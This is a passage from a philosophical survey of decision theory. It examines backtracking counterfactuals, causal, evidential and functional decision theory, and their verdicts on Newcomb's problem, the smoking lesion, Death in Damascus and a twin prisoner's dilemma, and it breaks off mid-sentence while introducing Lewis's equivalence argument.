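In *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, Horgan (1981) agrees that both readings exist and argues that the agent should use the backtracking one. It compares the two outcomes in which the predictor is right, worth $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the agent is almost certain that she will get one of them. On the standard reading, if she is in fact going to take both boxes, she compares $1,000 with the $0 she would have got by taking one box, in which case the predictor would have been wrong. Horgan argues that such a remote possibility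 shouldn't guide her choice, and concludes that she should take one box.

A two-boxer can reply that a very unlikely outcome can still matter to a decision. A sensible person is almost certain that she won't be poisoned by bleach, but she is right to consider poisoning when she decides not to drink any. Horgan's answer is that poisoning is unlikely only because she won't drink the bleach, and is likely given that she drinks it, whereas a wrong prediction is unlikely given either choice. But this answer uses conditional probabilities, so his argument now assumes that an agent should weigh outcomes by their probability conditional on her acts, which is EDT's rule and one that causalists reject.

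So the argument is circular in the same way as the two-boxer's use of Lewis. Each side compares the outcomes that are relevant under its own theory and finds that one reading of the counterfactual selects them. Horgan himself later called the dispute a stalemate.

Philosophers also disagree about how much the choice of reading matters. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) reports John Martin Fischer's claim that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still argue that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque one holds. Carlson thinks Fischer's argument is ingenious but unsuccessful. Even so, Fischer's position raises a question that Horgan passes over, namely whether a backtracking counterfactual can be true and yet be the wrong one to act on.

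### How far back to put the change

"Backtracking" covers suppositions that go back by different amounts. Suppose a predictor studies an agent's character on Monday and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. On Tuesday the agent, who is cautious with money, forms a motive for taking one box or both, and on Wednesday she acts:

```
character → prediction → contents of the box
character → motive → act
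```

To imagine a different act, she can put the change at any of three places.

| What she supposes different | Other facts that may differ as a result | The money |
|---|---|---|
| The act alone | Only what follows the act | As it is |
| The motive | The act, and anything else the motive led to on Tuesday | As it is |
| The character | The motive, the act and the prediction | May differ |

When an agent imagines acting differently, the further back she places the change, the more of the causes of her act may differ. If she changes only the act, her motive and character stay the same. If the change starts with her motive, her character stays the same, and if it starts with her character, only whatever formed her character stays the same.

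What the predictor examined determines how far back she must imagine a change for the money to differ. If the predictor had waited until Tuesday evening and examined the motive, imagining a different motive would be enough. Even then, imagining only a different act would not change the money.

Earlier changes are also less definite. If the agent imagines taking one box because she had a different character, she has to specify which one. She might have been more trusting, more superstitious, or less interested in $1,000, and each difference would have altered other parts of her life. She can instead suppose that she had a different decision procedure, but the next section covers whether that is a change in her past at all.

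An agent who supposes a different act may not be able to hold everything before it fixed. Viger, Hoefer and Viger argue that a rational person's decisions have to cohere with her other psychological states over time. They compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has been hit. In Newcomb's problem, they say, this coherence links the choice to the prediction through a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for two-boxing is mistaken.

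There is a good case that a choice with no connection to the rest of the agent's mind would be strange. Causalists already accept that the choice and the prediction have a common cause, but they deny that the agent should let the prediction vary when she supposes a different choice. A coherent agent is unlikely to change her mind suddenly, but supposing that she does can still be the right way to work out what an act would achieve.

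### Where the supposed history should branch

Fernandes offers a rule for how far back to go. Take an event A and rewind history to the latest time at which A and its absence were both reasonably probable, ideally about as probable as each other. Fernandes calls this the branchpoint. Then keep the history up to the branchpoint, suppose A, and ask how probable the consequence C is:

```
If A were the case, C would have probability P(C | A, Prior)
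```

"Prior" stands for the state of the world up to and including the branchpoint. If the laws are deterministic, it includes only the large-scale state, so that the probabilities needn't all be 0 or 1.

In Clare's case, the branchpoint is some time before she might have had a mishap. Suppose she was equally likely to come or not at that point, and that if she didn't come, the probability that she had a mishap is 90 per cent. The probability of a mishap at the branchpoint must then have been at least 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the rule leads back to a past that could easily have happened. It doesn't go back far enough to remove cafés or your friendship with Clare. It also doesn't have her swerve past the door at the last moment, which would be out of character.

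Other choices require hardly any change to the past. If Hamish is wondering whether to drink a glass of wine, the matter is open until he decides. We can work out whether it would give him a headache by keeping everything up to his deliberation fixed and reasoning forwards from there.

Newcomb's problem seems more like Clare's case. By the time the agent chooses, the money is either in the box or not, and given which it is, her choice is no longer evenly balanced. The same is true given the features of her character that the predictor relied on. The branchpoint would therefore come before those features were in place, and the prediction could vary with the choice. This seems to support Horgan, but Fernandes doesn't think such counterfactuals always show what an agent controls.

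Suppose someone very good at swatting flies decides to swat whenever a fly is in front of her and never otherwise. A fly appears and she decides to swat it. Once the fly was there, her decision was settled, so the branchpoint is earlier, when the fly might have gone elsewhere. By Fernandes's rule, if she hadn't decided to swat, there would have been no fly. This counterfactual is true, and someone who sees her sitting still can use it to infer that there is no fly. But it is useless to her as advice, since she would be foolish to keep still in order to get rid of the fly.

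The fly case is a better objection to Horgan than the bleach case because it doesn't depend on any opinion about Newcomb's problem. It isn't decisive, because the fly is a cause of her decision and she can see it, so an evidentialist would tell her to take the fly as given. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see the money, and the prediction doesn't cause her choice. But the fly case does show that a backtracking counterfactual can be true without being a guide to action.

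Fernandes concludes that counterfactuals have two uses and that no single reading suits both. One use is to support inferences from one event to another. For this, a supposed history has to keep the regularities of the actual world, so the supposed event needs a normal run-up and the past must vary. The other use is to show what an agent controls, which requires that the past not vary at all. Lewis wanted one reading for both uses. He kept the run-up short, but if we suppose that Clare turns away from the door, something still has to lead up to her turning, so a few moments of the past differ. He said that nothing definite and detailed about those moments depends on the later event. Fernandes thinks that a run-up short enough to prevent backtracking makes the counterfactual unreliable as evidence, and that any run-up at all stops it from showing exactly what Clare controls.

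To test for control, Fernandes prefers to ask whether an agent could use her decision to make an outcome more probable, given the evidence she has while deliberating reasonably. That evidence includes the agent's beliefs and desires. Once she takes these as given, she should learn nothing further about the past from her decision. This argument resembles the tickle defence and has the same weakness if the agent doesn't know her own mind well enough.

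The branchpoint rule also gives a surprising result for facts that are neither causes nor effects of an act. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin, and it is then tossed and lands heads. Most people would say that if you had bet on heads you would have won, because your bet couldn't have influenced the coin. Many theories therefore hold the outcome of the toss fixed. Fernandes doesn't hold it fixed, because the toss comes after the branchpoint, so on her theory you would have had only an even chance of winning. This disagreement makes no difference to you before the toss, since your credence in heads is one half either way. But it shows that not every theory holds fixed all the facts an act doesn't affect.

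### Are counterfactual and causal decision theory the same?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that an agent who chooses by counterfactuals need not be a causal decision theorist, and that a theory based on counterfactuals is better than one based on causation. Gallow replies that the two theories are the same.

In one of Hedden's cases, you want a window broken, and someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it if you do nothing. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other aside and break the window itself. Throwing would cause the result you want, but you have no reason to throw, since the window would break anyway. Hedden grants that every existing version of CDT gives the right advice, but he objects that they do so by abandoning the idea that one should judge acts by how likely they are to cause good results.

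Gallow distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. If you throw, your throw causes the window to break. But whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks, so you don't control whether it breaks. On Gallow's account, CDT has always been about influence and control, though its founders sometimes wrote carelessly of causing good results. This seems right, and it corrects the usual summary of CDT as choosing the act with the best expected effects, since the breaking would be an effect of your throw even though you have no influence on whether the window breaks.

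Another of Hedden's objections concerns acts that people value for their own sake. You have an hour before dinner and can go for a walk or stay in. You like walks, and you would rather have cake than jello, but the cook has already made one or the other. Because going for a walk is the walk itself and not a cause of it, Hedden infers that CDT would ignore the walk's value, whereas a counterfactual theory would count it, since you would be walking if you went.

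Gallow answers with a calculation. Let a walk with cake be worth 4, a walk with jello 2, staying in with cake 2 and staying in with jello 0. If cake and jello are equally likely, then

```
U(walk)    = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3
U(stay in) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
```

The walk counts because each outcome combines an act with a state. Likewise, the utilities in the previous section's formula for CDT depend on A as well as on K and C. Hedden also suggests that Lewis's dependency hypotheses might include which act you perform, because no act causally depends on itself. But Lewis's hypotheses describe how other things depend on your act, and he required each hypothesis to be compatible with every act open to you.

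Gallow claims that all the founders of CDT either used counterfactuals or accepted versions of their theories that did. They called the theory causal partly so that people with different accounts of causal influence could agree on it. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this view too ecumenical.

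Gibbard and Harper's formula differs in at least one real way, because it works only if there is always a fact about which outcome an act would bring about. Suppose someone offers you, for $100, a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, you should give no credence to "I would lose $99" or to "I would lose $100". The formula then values the ticket at zero, the same as keeping your money. Lewis avoided this by using counterfactuals about chances, such as "if you bought the ticket, the chance of heads would be one half". James Joyce doubted that there is always a fact about chances either. For example, there may be no fact about what the chance of your daughter becoming a dentist would be if you had one more child than you ever will. Gallow counts Hedden and Joyce as allies here, so the disagreement is among causalists rather than between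 causalists and Hedden.

The replies on the window and the walk succeed, but Gallow's claim that the theories are identical holds only for what he calls causal counterfactuals, which by definition hold fixed whatever the agent's choice doesn't influence. Hedden's theory uses the counterfactuals of ordinary English, and Hedden takes no official position on whether these backtrack in another of his cases, which involves bets on the laws of nature. If the ordinary reading backtracked in Newcomb's problem, an agent who followed Hedden's formula would take one box, while Gallow's causalist would take two. Gallow accepts that a theory using standard English counterfactuals could disagree in this way with one using causal counterfactuals.

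The definition also limits what we can prove with causal counterfactuals. Gallow says that if someone persuaded him that, on the causal reading, the laws of nature vary with his choice, he would conclude that his choice influences the laws. So an agent can't use a causal counterfactual to find out whether she can influence yesterday's prediction, because she needs to know what she influences before she knows what to hold fixed.

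## Changing the act or the decision procedure

An agent who wants the prediction to vary with her choice can imagine that she reasons exactly as she does now but that the reasoning leads to the other act. She needn't imagine that she had a different character on Monday. Functional decision theory rests on this supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares treat an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She compares two acts by asking what would happen if that same function returned each one.

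A function's output, such as the product of 12 and 12, is not an event and has no date. So supposing that an agent's decision procedure returns a different output does not obviously change the agent's past, whereas supposing that the agent had a different character would. But past events can depend on the output, as a prediction does if the predictor worked out what the agent's procedure would return.

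### Setting the output

FDT applies the method of intervention to a new kind of variable:

1. Add a variable F for the output of the agent's procedure in her present situation.
2. Draw an arrow from F to her act, and to anything else that computes or predicts that output.
3. Set F to one of the available acts and recalculate everything the arrows from F lead to.
4. Repeat this for the other acts, and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

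For Newcomb's problem, the graph is

```
F → act → money
F → prediction → contents of the opaque box → money
```

Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, whatever F is. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.99 if the agent sets F to "one box" and 0.01 if she sets it to "two boxes", so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. She therefore takes one box, without believing that her choice sends any signal back to the predictor.

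Having worked this out, she is almost sure that she will take one box, and so about 99 per cent sure that the million is there. Under CDT, she would then change her mind and take both boxes. Under FDT, she still takes one, because she evaluates taking both by supposing that her procedure returned "two boxes". On that supposition, the opaque box is probably empty, no matter how sure she is that it is in fact full.

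Yudkowsky and Soares give the two theories similar formulas. Let V be utility, P the agent's beliefs, G her graph and x what she has observed, and let E be the expected value according to P. Then

```
CDT:  choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
FDT:  choose the a that maximises E(V | do(F(P, G, x) = a))
```

A CDT agent sets her act and conditions on what she has observed, whereas an FDT agent uses her observations only to pick out which output to set. This difference matters greatly if the agent has seen what the predictor did. To use the second formula, an FDT agent needs only a name for the output F, and one can name the thousandth digit of pi without knowing what it is. The formula therefore isn't circular, even though her beliefs P include beliefs about F, and F is the output of a procedure that runs on P.

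FDT and EDT can still recommend different acts, as in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent may take $1 or $100. There is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will hit her and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had hit her. Under EDT, taking the $100 is therefore worth about −$900, so she takes the $1, as she expected. Under FDT, the ray doesn't depend on F, so its probability remains minute when she sets F to "$100", and she takes the $100, as she would under CDT.

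### Where the theories divide the facts

FDT keeps the form of CDT's formula but, as Isaacs and Levinstein point out, divides K from C at the output of the agent's procedure instead of at her act. This moves the prediction from K to C, so it can differ when the agent supposes a different choice, even if it comes before the act and the act can't influence it.

In Newcomb's problem, each theory holds fixed a fact that the other lets vary:

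| | Fixed when the agent supposes another choice | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Whether the opaque box is full | Whether the predictor was right |
| FDT | Whether the predictor was right | Whether the opaque box is full |

Once we know what the agent chose, whether the predictor was right determines whether the box was full, and vice versa. If she took one box and the predictor was right, for instance, the box was full. If she then supposes that she took both boxes, she must also suppose either that the predictor was wrong or that the box was empty, so she cannot hold everything else fixed.

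Isaacs and Levinstein add that FDT departs from CDT in two ways. It moves the line, and it uses a broader notion of influence, under which a procedure's output can influence a prediction without causing it.

### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the broader relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends subjunctively on that function. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, they will show 7336, even if their designs differ and no signal passes between them. But one calculator may be faulty, like an imperfect predictor, so someone who sees the first display can't be certain about the second.

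Yudkowsky and Soares argue that subjunctive dependence doesn't require a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but we would also expect a calculator found at the other end of the universe to give the right answer, even though its makers had discovered arithmetic for themselves. They count ordinary causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. A coincidental similarity between two calculators is not subjunctive dependence. If the calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo are both pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink had the scribe bought a green one.

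The calculator example makes the idea easy to grasp, but it doesn't yet distinguish it from evidential reasoning, because an evidentialist also infers the second display from the first. To distinguish the two kinds of reasoning, we would have to suppose that 6288 and 1048 had a different sum, and it is far from clear what that would involve.

### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares use an old puzzle called the smoking lesion to distinguish FDT from EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them a fatal cancer with probability 0.99. People without the lesion get the cancer with probability 0.01. An agent who doesn't know whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

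Under a simple form of EDT she refrains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, while under CDT she smokes, because smoking does not affect the lesion. The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem once the variables are renamed, with the lesion replacing the predisposition to take two boxes and death replacing the empty box. Gibbard and Harper inferred that a rational agent must either take two boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain.

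Under FDT she takes one box and smokes. The predictor's forecast depends on what her procedure returns, but the cancer does not, because the disease doesn't involve computing her decision. So F has an arrow to the prediction but not to the cancer. The probabilities and the influence of her act are the same in both problems, so to decide, an FDT agent also needs to know how each correlation arises.

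The lesion affects what the agent likes, which is one of the inputs to her procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two possible procedures, one for a woman who enjoys smoking and one for a woman who slightly dislikes it, and she doesn't know which one she is running. If she has the lesion with probability p, setting the output of the first procedure to "smoke" changes her act only with probability p. Smoking is then better by p × $1,000, or $300 if p is 0.3.

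Ellery Eells objected that an agent who can't tell whether she enjoys smoking is strange. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and add that the puzzle is unfair to EDT, because if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion. They advise philosophers to abandon the case. It still shows how FDT works, but it is poor evidence that FDT is better than EDT.

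To show that the lesion differs from the predictor, they also imagine giving a CDT agent the chance to make two binding promises. She would promise to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, but she would refuse to promise not to smoke, even before the cancer took hold. Causalists can accept this difference and explain it causally, since an early promise causes the predictor to fill the box, but no promise would remove the lesion. It doesn't follow that she should take one box when she has made no promise.

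### When the advice differs

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT, EDT and FDT agree if the act is correlated only with its own effects and with the procedure that produces it. CDT and FDT can differ only if some fact that the act does not affect depends on the same procedure and matters to the outcome. Tom's wine purchase doesn't meet this condition, because he buys the wine having found Ruth reliable over the years, without working out how she will reason tonight. FDT therefore agrees with CDT about whether she should cook, even when cooking is a nuisance and EDT disagrees with both. If Tom went through her reasoning step by step each time, his purchase would depend on her procedure.

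The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the dependence may be too weak to matter. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem works through the agent's procedure with probability s, and otherwise fills the box or leaves it empty without regard to her. Setting F to "one box" instead of "two boxes" raises the probability of the million by s, which adds s × $1,000,000 to her expected payoff but costs her $1,000. FDT therefore agrees with CDT unless s is more than 0.001.

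In Newcomb's problem, a causalist can complain that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Death in Damascus, a story in which no choice brings a reward. Death predicts perfectly where each person will be and writes it in his appointment book. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. Survival would be worth $1,000,000 to him. Under FDT, he supposes a different entry in the book for each choice, so he expects to die in either city, and he stays to save the $1,000. Under CDT, he holds the entry fixed, and the more strongly he expects to stay, the better fleeing looks. The two acts have equal expected value if he is 50.05 per cent sure that he will stay.

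Now suppose a stranger offers to sell him a coin for $1, and Death cannot predict how it will land. Letting the coin decide gives him an even chance of surviving. Under FDT, he buys it. Under CDT, if he has settled at 50.05 per cent, he values tossing the coin no more than staying or fleeing, so he declines the offer and dies. He knows all along that Death will find him wherever he chooses to go, but the suppositions he uses to compare his acts don't include this knowledge.

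### Physical and logical interventions

MacDermott and colleagues separate FDT's two departures from CDT using a variable for the agent's policy. They point out that a causal model must specify how to intervene on each variable, and that there are two ways to intervene on a policy. If two machines each compile the same source code into a policy, a physical intervention changes the compiled policy on one machine and leaves the other machine as it was. A logical intervention changes what the code compiles to wherever it runs, so the policy changes on both machines. Pearl's interventions are physical.

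A person can accept the usual argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem without accepting anything as unfamiliar as logical influence. If the predictor forecasts the choice by examining the agent's policy, a physical change to the policy will change the forecast. A causal decision theorist who evaluated policies instead of acts would therefore take one box. MacDermott and colleagues call her theory updateless CDT, because it also requires her to choose the policy without first conditioning on what she has observed. She would still defect against a copy of herself, since a physical change to her own policy doesn't change the copy's.

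Each kind of intervention gives a consistent theory of counterfactuals, but the theories contradict each other. For example, the sentence "If this machine had returned something else, the other one would have too" is true if we intervene logically but false if we intervene physically. We can't settle the disagreement by examining the machines, because both theories describe the same code and wiring.

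Yudkowsky and Soares think the physical supposition is the faulty one. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. But a calculator can malfunction and show 3159, and a causalist can say that she is imagining a malfunction of that sort. This may be an odd thing to imagine when choosing, but it is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares accuse CDT of "impossible interventions", but their own theory requires the agent to suppose that a sum comes out differently.

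Their argument about dominance is stronger. Two-boxers point out that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but that comparison already holds the prediction fixed. If we hold the predictor's accuracy fixed instead, switching from one box to two makes the agent worse off. Each way of supposing an act has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't be neutral support for any theory.

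MacDermott and colleagues raise what they call FDT's epistemic problem. In principle, an experiment can show what a physical intervention would do. One randomly assigns acts to many similar agents, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen, and records what happens. For updateless CDT, one assigns policies instead. But nobody can assign a different output to a mathematical function and observe the results. In simple cases we have a good idea of what to imagine, but there is no known way, even in principle, to check whether we have imagined it correctly.

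They suggest instead an evidential theory in which the agent conditions on her whole policy. This theory requires only correlations, which she can observe. They know of no problems on which it disagrees with FDT, except ones of doubtful coherence, such as the smoking lesion. For an evidentialist, the distinction between physical and logical control hardly matters, because what she decides here and now is evidence about what agents like her decide in situations like hers.

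### Supposing that a function returns something else

If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily. Supposing that it returns "two boxes" for that input means supposing something impossible, and philosophers call the resulting conditional a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

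Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives three reasons for doubting that an agent can reason in this way. First, in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false supposition. If FDT in fact leads to one-boxing, then on the supposition that it leads to two-boxing one can prove both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. Second, the agent's probabilities would no longer be coherent. She would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false, while also being certain of the supposition. Third, it isn't clear what else she should hold fixed. If her procedure gives one output here and another for a different problem, she has to know whether the second stays the same when she changes the first. Otherwise she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

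Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. But the mathematicians don't know which of the two is contradictory. An agent who is still deliberating may be in the same position about her own output, and she can then explore both possibilities without absurdity. The FDT agent in Newcomb's problem, however, is almost certain that her procedure returns "one box", and she still has to evaluate the other output.

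For their formal theory, Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operation that would take any logical sentence and revise the agent's beliefs to fit a world where that sentence is true, but they don't know how to define it. So they require the agent to have a graph that already shows which variables depend on which outputs. This prevents the explosion that worries Schwarz, because the agent derives only what the arrows lead to and never looks for a contradiction. However, they say it is not yet clear how to construct such a graph, or whether Pearl's framework can accommodate it. The arrows may be obvious when an agent faces someone who openly simulates her, but in a disputed case the graph will contain whatever its author believes about the dispute.

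Some researchers treat the agent as a computer program that uses proofs instead. The program looks for theorems such as "if I return b, I will get $10". In ordinary logic, such a conditional is true whenever its first part is false, which can lead the program to choose badly. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and it proves that it will take the $5. It can then prove that if it takes the $10, it will get nothing, because it will not take the $10. So it takes the $5, which makes the conclusion of the original proof true. The usual remedy is to make the program immediately perform any act it proves it won't perform. If its proofs are sound, it will then never find such a proof.

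Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, regards such rules as tricks that let an agent behave as though it had forgotten something about itself. He proposes instead that the agent explicitly set aside what it knows about which function it runs, and replace its actual function f with a similar function f′ that returns the other act. To keep the imagined history consistent, the agent makes the same replacement in every system linked to it, so a predictor who examined f in the actual world examined f′ in the imagined one. Chris_Leong admits that he hasn't said in what respects f′ must be similar to f.

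Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related idea, that the agent could ask what would happen if she used a different function, but they reject it as no improvement. They argue that the predictor has forecast the behavior of her actual function, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This seems wrong if she also imagines a different history. There is a possible world in which she had f′ all along and the predictor studied someone with f′.

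Schwarz makes a proposal of the same kind. He asks why an agent shouldn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents could exist, whatever theory they follow. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that an FDT agent holds fixed that she follows FDT, whatever she supposes, and Schwarz finds no reason for this in their paper.

His proposal removes the impossibility but again raises the question of what else the change affects. Suppose the agent facing the smoking lesion imagines being the kind who smokes. If she treats this as evidence, she will conclude that she probably has the lesion, and FDT loses its advantage over simple EDT. If she intervenes on her kind and cuts the arrow from the lesion, her chance of cancer stays the same and she can smoke. But this intervention also leaves any copy of her unchanged, as in updateless CDT. To get all of FDT's advice,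 she has to let her copies and predictors change with her while the lesion stays fixed, which again requires knowing what depends on her procedure.

The idea can be extended: if a program had acted differently, its code would have been different, and so would whatever it read when it inspected that code. This creates no contradiction, but the imagined worlds may be very different from the actual one. For example, suppose a program has always taken $10 when offered $5 or $10. The most likely world in which a program with that record takes the other option might be one where that option is now worth $100. Comparing outcomes with that world doesn't help a program that is actually choosing between $5 and $10.

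*Contaminated Worlds Theory* shows that a false sum could mean many things. "6288 + 1048 is not 7336" might mean that addition has one exception, in which case the order of adding would matter, since 1 + 6288 + 1047 would still be 7336. Or the numeral 1048 might stand for some other number. Likewise, supposing that FDT leads to two-boxing might mean that the procedure has a single exception, or that "FDT" names a different procedure. The essay tentatively suggests that an agent could use logical explosion by discarding any supposition that lets her prove everything, including 0 = 1. This would leave only the suppositions on which FDT returns its actual output. The essay concedes that FDT has no axioms from which to prove such things. A deeper problem is that the agent was supposed to find out what her procedure returns by comparing the acts, but this method discards the losing act without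 determining what it would have been worth.

### Whether two systems run the same procedure

Even with a good theory of counterpossibles, an agent would still need to know which systems run her procedure. William MacAskill points out in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that few predictors would need to run it. For example, a predictor might look only at nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent should then take both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the motivation for FDT, since the case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on how the predictor works.

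Heighn, in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, accepts the verdict and denies that it is a problem. If the predictor looks only at nationality, the agent's reasoning doesn't affect the forecast, and she should take the extra $1,000. This is consistent, but it limits what defenders of FDT can say about other cases. One-boxers leave richer on average in the Scottish case too. Defenders have to say that they are rich because they are Scots, and that an English person would gain nothing by imitating them. Causalists give the same kind of answer about the original problem, so the wealth of one-boxers can't by itself show that one-boxing is right.

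MacAskill next objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. Suppose that a physical process S inclines people to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. This is like the lesion, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that S acts through a person, who inspects S, sees that it will make someone take one box, and puts in the money. MacAskill presumes that the FDT agent should now take one box, because someone is making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that this should matter. He also imagines a series of cases in which S gradually becomes more like a predictor, so that at some point a tiny physical change changes FDT's advice.

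Heighn answers that it doesn't matter whether a person is involved. The person who inspects S is not working through the agent's procedure, so the agent should still take both boxes. How closely S resembles an agent doesn't matter either, so increasing the resemblance doesn't produce a jump.

Heighn is right about the first case, but one could rebuild the series so that S computes a little more of the agent's procedure at each step. The advice would switch somewhere along the way, which is not in itself an objection. EDT's advice also switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05 per cent, but the two acts are almost equally good at that point. FDT has a problem if dependence is all or nothing, because one-boxing would then be $1,000 worse than two-boxing at one step and $979,000 better at the next, even with a 99 per cent correlation throughout. An FDT agent who is unsure whether S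 computes her procedure can smooth out this jump by weighting the possibilities by their probability. But if she knows exactly what S does, and that it reproduces only, say, her attitude to risk, she has no such uncertainty, and FDT as it stands has no measure of how much this partial likeness should count.

In the last of these objections, MacAskill denies that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the calculator computes the same answers as ours in a different notation. MacAskill concludes that the choice of interpretation is arbitrary. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then be arbitrary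 too, and so would FDT's advice.

Heighn replies that the machines run different algorithms but share the part that works out the correct answer, before the foreign machine changes the sign. Both therefore depend on the same function, however people read the displays. This seems a good answer to the example, because subjunctive dependence requires only that the outputs vary together, not that they be identical. The agent cares only about whether the million is in the box, and a predictor who writes "two" to mean that the agent will take one box still puts it there when she expects one-boxing.

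But to find a shared part, one must first treat certain states of the machines as standing for numbers. MacAskill notes that on most accounts of computation there are many ways to do this, and that under some of them one physical process runs many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to match the agent's procedure under one of these mappings, then supposing a different output would change the economy as well. One could exclude most such accidents by requiring the match to hold for other inputs too. A real calculator would have shown a different number if someone had pressed different keys, whereas a stretch of economic history that fitted one calculation would probably not have fitted another. This test uses ordinary causal counterfactuals about the machine, so the theory would need them even to determine where its own kind of dependence holds. The test is least needed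 when two agents are exact duplicates, because any way of interpreting one as running a procedure applies equally well to the other.

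## Twins in a prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma between twins is the clearest case of two agents following the same procedure. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their paper with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, here called Anna and Beth. The twins sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason the same way from the same considerations. Each wants only money for herself.

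| | Beth cooperates | Beth defects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Anna $0, Beth $1,001,000 |
| Anna defects | Anna $1,001,000, Beth $0 | $1,000 each |

Something made the twins alike, perhaps a shared upbringing or, if they are programs, shared source code:

```
shared origin → Anna's procedure → Anna's act → payoffs
shared origin → Beth's procedure → Beth's act → payoffs
```

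The twins' shared origin is upstream of both acts, but Beth's act is neither upstream nor downstream of Anna's, as with Tom's purchase of the wine. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes Death's location in the same terms, because Death's location and the traveller's choice also share a cause and neither influences the other.

### The case under each supposition

Under CDT, Anna uses a single credence q that Beth cooperates:

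```
U(cooperate) = q × 1,000,000
U(defect)    = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000
```

Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever q is. Beth reasons in the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

Under EDT, what matters is how likely Beth is to match Anna's act. If that probability is p whichever act Anna performs, then

```
V(cooperate) = p × 1,000,000
V(defect)    = p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000
```

Cooperating is better if p is more than 0.5005.

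For FDT, let s be the probability that Beth runs Anna's procedure. Otherwise Beth acts independently and cooperates with some probability r. When Anna sets her procedure's output, she changes Beth's act only in the case where they share the procedure:

```
U(cooperate) = s × 1,000,000 + (1 − s) × r × 1,000,000
U(defect)    = 1,000         + (1 − s) × r × 1,000,000
```

Cooperating is better if s is more than 0.001.

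These thresholds depend on the example's payoffs. If Beth's cooperation is worth M to Anna and defecting earns Anna an extra k, the threshold is (1 + k/M)/2 for p and k/M for s. If k stays at $1,000 but M is $2,000, the thresholds rise to 0.75 and 0.5.

Here 0.5005 and 0.001 express the same condition. Beth is certain to match Anna if they share a procedure. If they don't, and r is one half, she matches Anna half the time. So p = s + (1 − s)/2, which gives s = 2p − 1. If r is not one half, a match is more likely after one of Anna's acts than after the other, but the average of the two probabilities is still (1 + s)/2, and EDT's advice depends only on that average. These calculations assume that Anna's act is no evidence about whether Beth shares her procedure.

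EDT and FDT can recommend different choices if the correlation has another source. Suppose Anna and Beth are strangers who reason quite differently, but sunshine makes people in their town generous without their noticing it. They match 90 per cent of the time, and s is zero. Under EDT, Anna cooperates, because cooperating is worth $900,000 to her and defecting $101,000. Under FDT, she defects, because Beth's generosity comes from the weather and would be the same whatever Anna's procedure returned. If Anna could feel the sunshine's effect on her mood, she could take it as given and would then defect under EDT too.

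### Lewis's equivalence argument

David Lewis thought that philosophers who called this dilemma "related" to Newcomb's problem were understating the matter. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, lets each prisoner defect by taking $1,000 from a transparent box. If a prisoner leaves the thousand, the other one receives a million. The payoffs are those of Anna and Beth, and Anna's situation has three features:

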